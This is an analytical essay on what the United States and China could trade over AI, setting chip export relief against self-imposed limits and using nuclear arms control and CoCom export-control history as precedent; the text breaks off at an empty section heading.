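# Limiting One's Own Capabilities or Easing Restrictions on a Rival: What the United States and China Can Trade over AI

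## Limits on oneself and restrictions on a rival

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each controls goods that the other needs to build it. American companies design the most advanced AI chips and make much of the software for designing chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets, motors and chipmaking machinery. Each government has restricted sales of these goods to the other country, and each has offered to ease its restrictions as part of a deal.

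In the nuclear treaties that began with SALT I in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits on their own weapons. Over AI, the United States and China can most readily offer to ease their restrictions on each other. Doing so may calm the rivalry, or it may only change how fast one side advances.

Self-limitation is a state's commitment to cap, reduce or forgo some capability or conduct of its own. Denial means restricting a rival's access to goods, technology or services that it needs to build a capability. States usually do this through export controls, which are rules that forbid or require a licence for sales of listed items to listed countries or firms, or for listed uses. Relief means relaxing or suspending denial, or granting licences for sales it would otherwise block, as a concession. Sometimes a government imposes a restriction partly to give it up later,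 as a bargaining chip, much as a government might start a missile programme to give its negotiators something to trade.

Arms control in the usual sense means that both sides limit themselves. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron" because the parties must have mutual restraint as their goal. An export control, by contrast, needs no consent from its target and leaves the exporter's own forces unchanged. Some measures fit both descriptions. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that limits exports of certain missiles, among the successes of arms control. Its members limit their own sales, which denies the missiles to would-be buyers.

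Efforts to restrict a rival's AI have focused on chips because they supply compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. With more compute, a developer can train larger models, try more experiments and run more copies of a finished model at once. Governments also have some chance of stopping shipments of advanced chips, which are physical objects made in a handful of factories, whereas people can copy algorithms and trained models across a border in minutes. Hardware is also easier to count than software, and Lamberth and Scharre name restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way for each party to verify that the other is keeping its side of a deal.

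### Four kinds of exchange

The classic trade is restraint for restraint, in which each side limits itself on condition that the other does too. This does not always need a treaty. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay that *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed to the halt in nuclear testing that Washington and Moscow were then observing without a signed agreement. Each side was forgoing improvements to its weapons, and each would probably have resumed testing if the other had. Lamberth and Scharre draw the same lesson from a much longer series of cases, concluding that fear that a rival will respond in kind does more to restrain states than the legal status of an agreement.

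In an exchange of relief for restraint, one side eases its restrictions on a rival and the other limits one of its own capabilities. The standard example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which traded sanctions relief for limits on enriching uranium. Because the two concessions differ in kind, there is no obvious way to judge how much of one should be traded for the other. Each side can also threaten to reverse its own concession, one by restoring its restrictions and the other by restarting its programme.

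Two states that restrict each other's access to inputs can also agree to ease those restrictions together. Both then get more inputs than they had before, and neither promises to build less of anything. Finally, a government can ease restrictions for nothing or for money, as when Washington sought a share of the revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The buyer's government then has no obligation to limit its own capabilities in return.

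Real deals often combine limits on oneself with eased restrictions on a rival. Schelling thought bundling helped, because a single measure tends to favour one side and the biases cancel as a package grows. But in a large package it becomes hard to say which concession was given in return for which, or what one side may withdraw if the other defaults on a single item.

### What "stable" means

The term "stabilise", when applied to a deal between rivals, comes from nuclear strategy. Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), ranks as the most important book on the subject. Schelling and Halperin started from the view that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants,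 limiting the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Krepon's earlier post, Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), presents this alongside other definitions from the same years. Henry Kissinger defined the task more narrowly, as maintaining an equilibrium between retaliatory forces without trying to eliminate them.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Without it, two governments that both prefer peace can still end up at war. If striking first gives a large advantage and war already looks likely, each has a reason to attack simply because the other might. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that a government in that position sees the alternative to attacking as being attacked, not peace. Forces that can survive a first strike reduce the incentive to attack first.

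Arms race stability means that neither side expects to gain by rushing to build more weapons. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, treats it and crisis stability as one problem on different timescales. A state that fears a disarming attack can fire first within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Acton says this discovery partly explains why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and links similar fears to the long Soviet build-up he authorised the same year.

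Acton's definition is stricter than the one above, because he counts a build-up as instability only when fear of the other side's first strike motivates it. Much of the spending on AI has other motives, such as profit, so a test for AI deals has to account for any expected gain from racing.

Stability is also not the same as having fewer weapons. Schelling left open whether negotiators should seek more, fewer or different arms. He suspected that arms races might be more violent when they start from a low level, because a little cheating then gives a large advantage.

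Not every government wants stability all the time. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) recalls that in July 1961, only months after Schelling's book on mutual restraint came out, President Kennedy had a memo from him on Berlin. It advised planning any nuclear use as part of "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". The United States wanted to protect allies deep in hostile territory, and a perfectly stable balance would have made its threats on their behalf less believable. A government that believes it can win the AI race may also prefer a less stable balance. The weaker side has doubts too. Acton reports that much Chinese writing treats balance and symmetry as integral to strategic stability, and concludes that the classic theory cannot apply directly to a relationship as lopsided as the one with the United States.

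### The commitment problem

Two states may fail to make a deal that would leave both better off, because no higher authority can enforce their agreements. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, begins with the puzzle that war is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is the commitment problem, in which a party's later strength would tempt it to break or reopen the terms, and the other party can foresee this. The deal can fail even if neither party is deceitful or misreads the other.

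The problem is worst when the thing on offer is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for a few small islands near Leningrad, which he apparently believed he needed to protect the city in a European war. The Finnish government refused, expecting him to use the islands as leverage for further demands. War followed, though both sides clearly wanted to avoid it, and Fearon thinks that Stalin's inability to commit himself to making no further demands may have helped cause it. In a separate paper on bargaining over such objects, Fearon calls this the problem of appeasement. Chips, like the islands, are valuable in themselves and also strengthen the receiver's position in the next negotiation.

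How much a concession matters depends on its size and speed. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) models two states whose chances of winning a war depend on how much territory they already hold. If each small transfer shifts those chances only slightly, the states never fight, because the receiver asks for a little more each round and the giver, who would do no better by fighting, yields. But if one transfer would make the receiver's chances jump, the giver may prefer to fight before handing it over. When the states are patient and war would destroy a fraction *d* of what they are fighting over, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain. If war would destroy a fifth, for example, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

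These are models of war, whereas in a dispute over exports the giver's alternative to a deal is usually to keep the restrictions in place. As in the models, though, relief makes the receiver stronger, and it may then ask for better terms. Powell's result suggests that gradual relief is less likely to end in a sudden break. This should reassure the giver only a little, because many small concessions can add up to a very large one.

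Fearon also suggests that a rising state may do well to limit the sources of its own new strength, because a rival then has less reason to attack before it is too late. Self-limitation can therefore ease the problem that relief can aggravate. But Fearon explains the old European practice of compensation in the same way, in which a power that had gained territory let the others gain some too so that they would not fight to stop it. Relief from a leading state might serve as compensation of this kind, depending a good deal on whether the rival is catching up or falling behind.

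### An example with invented numbers

In this invented example, State A has 100 units of compute and State B has 20. A's stock doubles every year. B's stock grows by 60% a year under restrictions and would double every year if they were eased.

Under denial, B reaches 100 units in about 3.4 years (20 × 1.6^t = 100). With relief, it takes about 2.3 years (20 × 2^t = 100). Suppose both states agree to stop at 100.

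| | B reaches 100 after | A's stock at that moment | Stocks after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, denial | 3.4 years | about 1,070 | A 3,200, B about 210 |
| No cap, relief | 2.3 years | 500 | A 3,200, B 640 |
| Cap at 100, denial | 3.4 years | 100 | A 100, B 100 |
| Cap at 100, relief | 2.3 years | 100 | A 100, B 100 |

Without the cap, relief lets B build faster but limits neither side. It could still help, because it holds the ratio between the two at five to one, while denial lets it widen to about fifteen to one in five years, and a state that sees its position worsening every year may be more inclined to act rashly. But both sides keep building, and even with relief the gap in units doubles every year.

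Under the cap, the only effect of relief is that B reaches the ceiling 1.1 years sooner. Once B has reached it both with and without relief, the two cases are identical.

The obvious objection is that A would be foolish to sign, because it would have to stop growing on the first day, while B, which is 80 units short of the ceiling, would not be restricted for at least two years. B would then have to keep its promise when it is at its strongest, which is the commitment problem again. A would want at least inspections, and probably also another concession that B has to deliver immediately. The height of the ceiling also matters, for the reason Schelling gave. If both are capped at 100 and B hides an extra 50 units, B has 50% more than A. Under a cap of 1,000, the same 50 units would give B a 5% lead.

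### What a government can take back

A government that regrets granting relief can stop future sales, but it cannot recall the goods it has delivered or the skills that engineers have learned by working with them. In the example, if A grants relief without a cap for two years and then withdraws it, B holds 80 units instead of the 51 it would have had under unbroken denial. B keeps the difference and continues to grow from the higher base. The threat of a cut-off still has force because chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a buyer that depends on new deliveries will eventually feel the loss.

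Restrictions lose force as the target finds substitutes. A state that is denied a product, or expects to be, has good reason to build its own factories, look for other suppliers and design its products around what it can get. Once it has an adequate replacement, the threat to withhold the original has little effect. Easing restrictions may slow the search for substitutes, because firms will often buy the better foreign product while they can, but a government that has been cut off once is unlikely to abandon the search altogether.

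A state that limits its own capabilities loses time, but it usually keeps its factories and engineers and can start again. After two years under the cap, A would have 100 units instead of 400, but it would still be able to double that number. If the deal also required a state to destroy weapons or dismantle plants, rebuilding them would take longer than resuming growth and would be harder to hide.

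### Four questions for each case

The exchanges that the United States has made with the Soviet Union, Iran and China differ in almost every way, including what the parties thought they were getting, but they can be compared using four questions.

- What did a government give? It may have limited a capability of its own or eased a restriction on someone else, and official statements tend to call both "concessions".
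- What came back? The return may be restraint, relief, money or nothing, and a promise to hold talks counts for little until the talks produce something.
- Did the deal bound any total? A ceiling does not guarantee stability, but without one, relief acts only on the pace of the competition.
- What remained when the deal ended? Delivered goods and learned skills stay with the receiver, while a licence or a suspension can disappear overnight.

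## US–Soviet nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting their long-range nuclear weapons in 1969, and the United States and Russia signed the last treaty of the series in 2010. In each treaty, both governments accepted limits on their own weapons in exchange for limits on the other's. None of the treaties eased Western controls on technology sales to the Soviet Union, which continued throughout the Cold War.

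### The freeze of 1972

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited defences against such missiles.

The negotiators counted launchers, meaning underground silos and launch tubes on submarines, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. Satellites could not see missiles in warehouses or warheads under nose cones.

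Neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the resulting totals at 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones. A protocol, printed in *1972 SALT I* (1972), set the limits for submarines.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
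| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| All launchers at the starting level | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each side could add submarine launch tubes up to its ceiling only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, so its total could not grow. To go from 656 tubes to 710, the United States had to retire 54 older ICBM launchers, which would have left it with 1,000 silos and the same total of 1,710 launchers. The Soviet Union could add 210 tubes on the same terms.

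Washington accepted the lower number partly because it had little to build in those five years. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of the signing, projected that the Soviet Union, which was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, could have 80 to 85 of them by 1977. The next American submarine could not be ready before 1978, even if work went at full speed. The notes read like a defence of the deal and extrapolate from a fast rate of production, but they also concede that Moscow may never have intended to add ICBMs. If so, the freeze on silos prevented no planned construction, though it did bind Moscow to a limit that Washington could otherwise only have guessed at.

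The United States also had more warheads and about three times as many long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. Many senators still disliked the unequal totals. Congress, led by Henry Jackson, asked the president to seek equal levels in any later treaty.

Missiles on trucks or trains were harder to monitor because a satellite might miss them. According to a history of the agreement from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs for that reason. When it failed to get the ban, it formally declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

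### Why a limit on one's own defences could reassure a rival

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each. According to FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, the two governments chose the number and location of these areas to prevent either country from defending its whole territory, so each side's retaliatory missiles could still get through.

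A nationwide missile defence can alarm a rival because it is most useful to a country that has already struck first, so building one can look like preparation for a first strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 warheads and expects 150 to survive a surprise attack. If its enemy has no defences, those 150 can still reach the enemy's cities, which gives the enemy a strong reason not to attack. If the enemy has 200 good interceptors spread across its territory, perhaps 10 or 20 warheads get through. The same interceptors would make much less difference against all 1,000 warheads arriving at once.

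A country threatened by a rival's missile defences can restore its position by adding warheads, so a race in defences can become a race in offensive weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the ABM Treaty with removing that incentive and so helping to make later cuts possible. The American missile programmes of the 1960s give some support to this view, because the Pentagon justified putting several warheads on each missile largely as a way to overwhelm the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

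The treaty also limited radars, which take years to build, whereas interceptors can be produced comparatively quickly. A country that already had the right radars could abandon the treaty and soon have a national defence. The two sides therefore promised not to build even a "base" for such a defence. The State Department interpreted this as ruling out suitable radars, even those built for another purpose.

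Many Americans never accepted the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because they thought it perverse for a government to promise to leave its own people exposed. President Reagan rejected the idea in 1983 when he proposed a shield against missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, arguing that the United States needed protection from smaller states with a few missiles. Russia did not respond with an immediate build-up, but in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and described them as an answer to American defences.

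### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

The United States had a missile defence to trade in 1972 because Nixon had decided to build one. In March 1969 he announced Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors to protect ICBM silos. Many scientists doubted that its radars would survive an attack. That August an amendment to stop its deployment failed in the Senate on a tied vote. By 1970, with the talks under way, the administration was telling senators that cancelling the system would weaken its negotiators.

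There is a decent case that missile defence worked as a bargaining chip for the United States. When President Johnson urged limits on defences in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed the idea. After the Americans decided to deploy defences, Soviet negotiators came to want limits on them so much that they proposed signing an agreement on defences alone. The Americans refused without some limit on offensive missiles, and in May 1971 the two governments announced they would work on both. On this account, Washington gave up most of Safeguard in exchange for the freeze on Soviet launchers.

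The change in Moscow has other possible explanations. The defences around the city were expensive and not very good, and American scientists had been making the case against missile defence to their Soviet colleagues for years. Nobody can show what Soviet negotiators would have accepted if the Senate had voted the other way.

A government that builds a weapon as a bargaining chip has to persuade its rival that it will deploy the weapon if the talks fail. To do that, it must spend substantial sums and tell its own legislators that the country needs the weapon. Contractors, officers and politicians then gain a stake in keeping it. Under the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States kept the right to finish two missile-defense sites. Two years later, the two sides cut the allowance to one site each in the treaty's only amendment, which *SALT Treaties* also records. The American army completed its site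 in North Dakota anyway, at a cost of about $6 billion. The site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down.

The United States could at least give up Safeguard, its missile defense system, as a bargaining chip. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief adviser on the talks, supported a new long-range cruise missile partly so that he would have something to trade in the next round. But the Pentagon came to want to keep the missile, and it became one of the hardest items to settle. Even for the 1972 freeze, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support conditional on funding for two new weapons, the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber.

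### What the launcher ceilings missed

The Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had begun in 1970 to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which carry several warheads and release each towards a different target.

By the late 1970s the United States had the same 1,054 missile silos as in 1972, but 550 of them now held Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. The other 504 held single-warhead missiles, for a total of 2,154 warheads. Of the 656 submarine tubes, 496 held Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads each, and the other 160 held older missiles that count as one warhead each, for a total of about 5,100. The frozen force of 1,710 launchers could deliver more than 7,000 warheads, not counting those on bombers.

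According to Pentagon reports of the time, American missiles and bombers carried about 5,700 nuclear weapons in mid-1972 and 9,200 at the start of 1980. The Soviet total was about 2,500 in 1972. It rose more slowly at first because Soviet MIRVs were not ready for deployment until the middle of the decade, then reached about 6,000 by 1980. Both governments observed the freeze throughout, even after it formally lapsed in 1977.

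MIRVs were also bad for crisis stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker can destroy 500 silos by firing all 1,000 missiles, which leaves it with none and its victim with 500. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. In reality, each side also had submarines at sea and bombers in the air, so the advantage was never so complete. But by the end of the decade the 308 largest Soviet missiles could carry about 3,000 warheads, nearly three for each American silo, and fear of a disarming strike became a major issue in American politics.

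In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. The United States proposed banning testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. This would have preserved its lead, because American engineers had already done much of their testing. The Soviet Union refused inspections and proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, which would have let its engineers catch up. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs when there was still time to prevent it.

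The freeze on launchers made arms race stability worse in one respect, because the easiest way to expand a force was then to put more warheads on each launcher. The claim that nobody can count and cap AI is based on a similar suspicion that any cap would miss the quantity that matters.

### Inspections can help an attacker

Governments could have verified a limit on warheads in the 1970s only by looking inside missiles, which the Soviet Union would not allow. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 paper by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers a general explanation for such refusals.

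Coe and Vaynman begin from a puzzle that resembles Fearon's puzzle about war. Two rivals who each spend heavily on weapons often end up in much the same relative position as before, but poorer. They should be able to agree on that position in advance and save the money, yet such agreements are historically uncommon. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to discover cheating in time to respond, but that information may also reveal where the forces are, how few there are or how to destroy them. If a credible limit requires more monitoring than a state can safely permit, no deal is possible, even when both governments want one.

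Coe and Vaynman argue that stronger inspections can make agreement harder, whereas the usual complaint is that inspections are too weak. They apply their argument to the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of global arms spending over two centuries.

The Iraqi case shows why a government might resist inspection even when it has little to hide. Saddam Hussein's government had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the mid-1990s but kept obstructing UN inspectors. It had enemies who wanted to overthrow it, and by several accounts American planners used information from the inspections to choose targets for the 1998 bombing of Iraq.

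Early Soviet policy is also consistent with the argument. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft, and Khrushchev rejected this as espionage. The Soviet Union was then much weaker than Washington feared, with few bombers and no ICBMs, and photographs would have shown how weak it was and where its targets were. By 1972, however, American satellites were taking such photographs anyway. Hardened silos were also difficult to destroy even when an attacker knew where they were, and a rival could know how many submarines a fleet had without knowing where they patrolled.

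The failure to ban MIRVs is harder to attribute to a single cause. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would explain why Moscow refused inspectors, but the two proposals also suggest that each side wanted a ban only on terms that favoured it. Even if complete transparency had been possible without endangering either side, they might still have disagreed about when to stop testing.

### From SALT II to New START

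The later treaties moved from launchers towards warheads, and from ceilings above existing forces towards actual cuts.

| Treaty | Main limits on each side | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250; 1,320 of them with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles | The Senate never ratified it; both sides broadly observed it until 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
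| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, carrying 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules | Both sides completed their cuts in 2001; the treaty expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, 800 launchers in all | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

SALT II gave the two sides equal totals, as Jackson had demanded, and for the first time limited the number of warheads that each type of missile could carry. Its ceilings were high enough that both could keep adding warheads. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

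The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best example of a bargaining chip working as its owners said it would. In December 1979 the NATO allies announced that they would deploy 572 new American missiles in Western Europe unless Moscow agreed to limit its own missiles aimed at the region. The first missiles arrived in 1983, after large protests. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy the whole category on both sides. The Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Much depended on Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce military spending and was willing to accept an unequal trade. His predecessors had walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived.

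Gorbachev also accepted inspectors on Soviet soil. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice, but when Moscow was willing, Washington scaled back the request because its intelligence agencies and defence contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore also applied to the United States, the more open of the two societies.

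Inspectors later checked compliance with START I and New START under rules that limited what they could learn. On a visit to a missile base under New START, for example, they could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors could therefore verify the number while learning little that would help anyone build or destroy the weapon.

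New START limited each country to 800 launchers, including those out of service. FAS's *The Aftermath* explains that the aim was to stop either country from keeping a reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly load. However, the treaty did not limit the thousands of warheads in storage, and many missiles could carry more warheads than they did.

### The end of New START and what has replaced it

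Presidents Biden and Putin extended New START in 2021 by the five years its terms allowed. In early 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation because of American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States then withheld its own. According to FAS, the State Department still continued to report that it saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. In its 2024 report, the department said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of that year.

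In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. According to a statement by the Deep Cuts Commission, his condition was that the United States act "in a similar spirit" and avoid steps that would upset the balance of deterrence. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered it. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that officials discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi just before the treaty lapsed. Trump then said he wanted a new and better treaty.

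For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped either country's strategic forces. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports that he also said Washington seemed to be in no hurry to exceed them. The United States made no matching promise, and in the same week a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, pointed out that it had reserve warheads that the president could order into service.

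This kind of restraint can last, as the test moratorium that Schelling described in 1960 did for a while. It is more fragile without inspections, because each government has to judge from satellites and intercepted signals whether the other is still keeping to the limits, and those methods are worst at showing how many warheads a missile carries.

The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed arsenals quickly. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that the American military has about 3,700 warheads, about 1,770 of them deployed. The deployed figure includes bombs in Europe that New START never covered and about 300 weapons at bomber bases, where the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), crews could load stored weapons onto American bombers within days or weeks. Adding a realistic 400 to 500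 warheads to submarines would take many months, and doubling the 400 on ICBMs would take years. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds to its bombers. If both countries went as far as possible, which FAS considers highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

Russia is also in a good position to build. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia has nearly completed a decades-long programme to replace most of its Soviet-era nuclear forces. The American replacement programme is behind schedule. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, warned senators in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States started a race to load more warheads.

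Talks on a successor had not begun by the autumn. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization said they regretted that Putin's proposal to preserve the limits had failed (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

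Eight days later Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they set no limits and no date. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear arms control talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries. But he said, in Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), that meetings of the three leaders might bring detailed work on the subject closer.

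China's position is the largest obstacle to the treaty Trump says he wants. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each. An equal ceiling would either let China build several times as many warheads as it has now or require the other two to make enormous cuts first. A freeze at present levels would formally commit China to a smaller arsenal than theirs. Beijing says the two larger powers should reduce their arsenals before it joins any negotiation on numbers.

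### The sceptics' case

The British-American strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail at the task its supporters set for it. In his view, political conflict causes wars and arms races, and weapons are a symptom. He called the result the arms control paradox. Rivals who might go to war need limits on their weapons but cannot agree on any that matter, because each is looking for an advantage and neither trusts the other. States that can agree on serious limits are no longer likely to fight, so they hardly need them.

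SALT I gives this argument a good deal of support. Its launcher ceilings mostly matched what the two sides had or planned to have, and the competition moved to warheads. The deep cuts came after Gorbachev had begun to end the Cold War, and some of the largest were made outside treaties. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, without inspections or a signed agreement. New START stopped working soon after relations broke down over Ukraine.

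Sceptics also argue that one side can cheat and the other can do little about it. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation for six years. The United States protested and debated how to respond, but stayed in the treaty because leaving would also have freed Moscow from the limits on missile defences.

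The current case against extending New START concerns China as well as Russia. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026) quotes American officials who say that Russia stopped carrying out the treaty in 2023, so an extension would have bound only the United States. They add that limits from 2010 make no sense when the United States may soon face two nuclear equals. The first argument is overstated, given the State Department's own findings on Russian numbers. The second is more serious, because a ceiling on two countries can leave both feeling less secure if a third is free to expand its arsenal.

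Defenders of the treaties reply first that some important limits took effect when the rivalry was far from over. Nixon signed the 1972 agreements within weeks of ordering the mining of North Vietnamese harbours where Soviet ships were unloading. Both governments then refrained for thirty years from building a national missile defence, though each had the money to attempt one. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a real violation, but the Soviet government admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

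They also argue that predictability has value even when a ceiling rules out little. A military planner who doesn't know roughly what the other side will have in five years has to plan for the worst, and the rival's planners will see the result and respond. Under New START the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons before Russia suspended its participation. It is hard to measure how much building this prevented, though FAS notes that both countries designed their replacement programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits.

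The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it had 12,187 in January 2026, although the number in military stockpiles had risen by about 130 in a year. Gray's argument explains much of the overall decline, since better relations made it possible. It explains less well why reductions continued after relations soured again. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the United States responded with sanctions, but both countries kept cutting their deployed forces and met New START's limits on schedule in February 2018.

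## Western controls on technology sales to the Soviet Union

While Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their own weapons, the United States and its allies restricted what the Soviet Union could buy. They coordinated these restrictions from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. In the 1970s, during the calmer period called détente, American officials began to offer easier trade in return for better Soviet behaviour, and some hoped this would also help with arms control.

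### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. By 1953 Japan and most of the rest of NATO had joined, and Spain and Australia brought the total to seventeen in the 1980s. The members restricted sales to the Soviet Union, its allies in Eastern Europe, and China.

CoCom's members never signed a treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), calls CoCom a "gentlemen's agreement" and says it was probably never written down. CoCom could not punish a member for breaking the rules, and each government enforced them under its own laws. The informality suited European governments that did not want to defend an embargo in parliament. West German officials thought a formal organisation would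 probably collapse.

At first the United States could pressure its allies because they needed its money. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with the East was about $1.8 billion. Congress later threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but no president carried out the threat. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

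CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Most arguments concerned the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell some of these at all, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to monitor how buyers used the rest. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976.

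A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception. The members considered requests every week, and all of them had to agree, which they usually did. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests, approved 836 and rejected 31, with the rest withdrawn or still pending. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests, yet it submitted 419 of the total itself, largely because American companies led the world in computers. Its allies noticed the contrast, and some suspected that Washington delayed their requests to help American firms.

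### How much the controls slowed the Soviet Union

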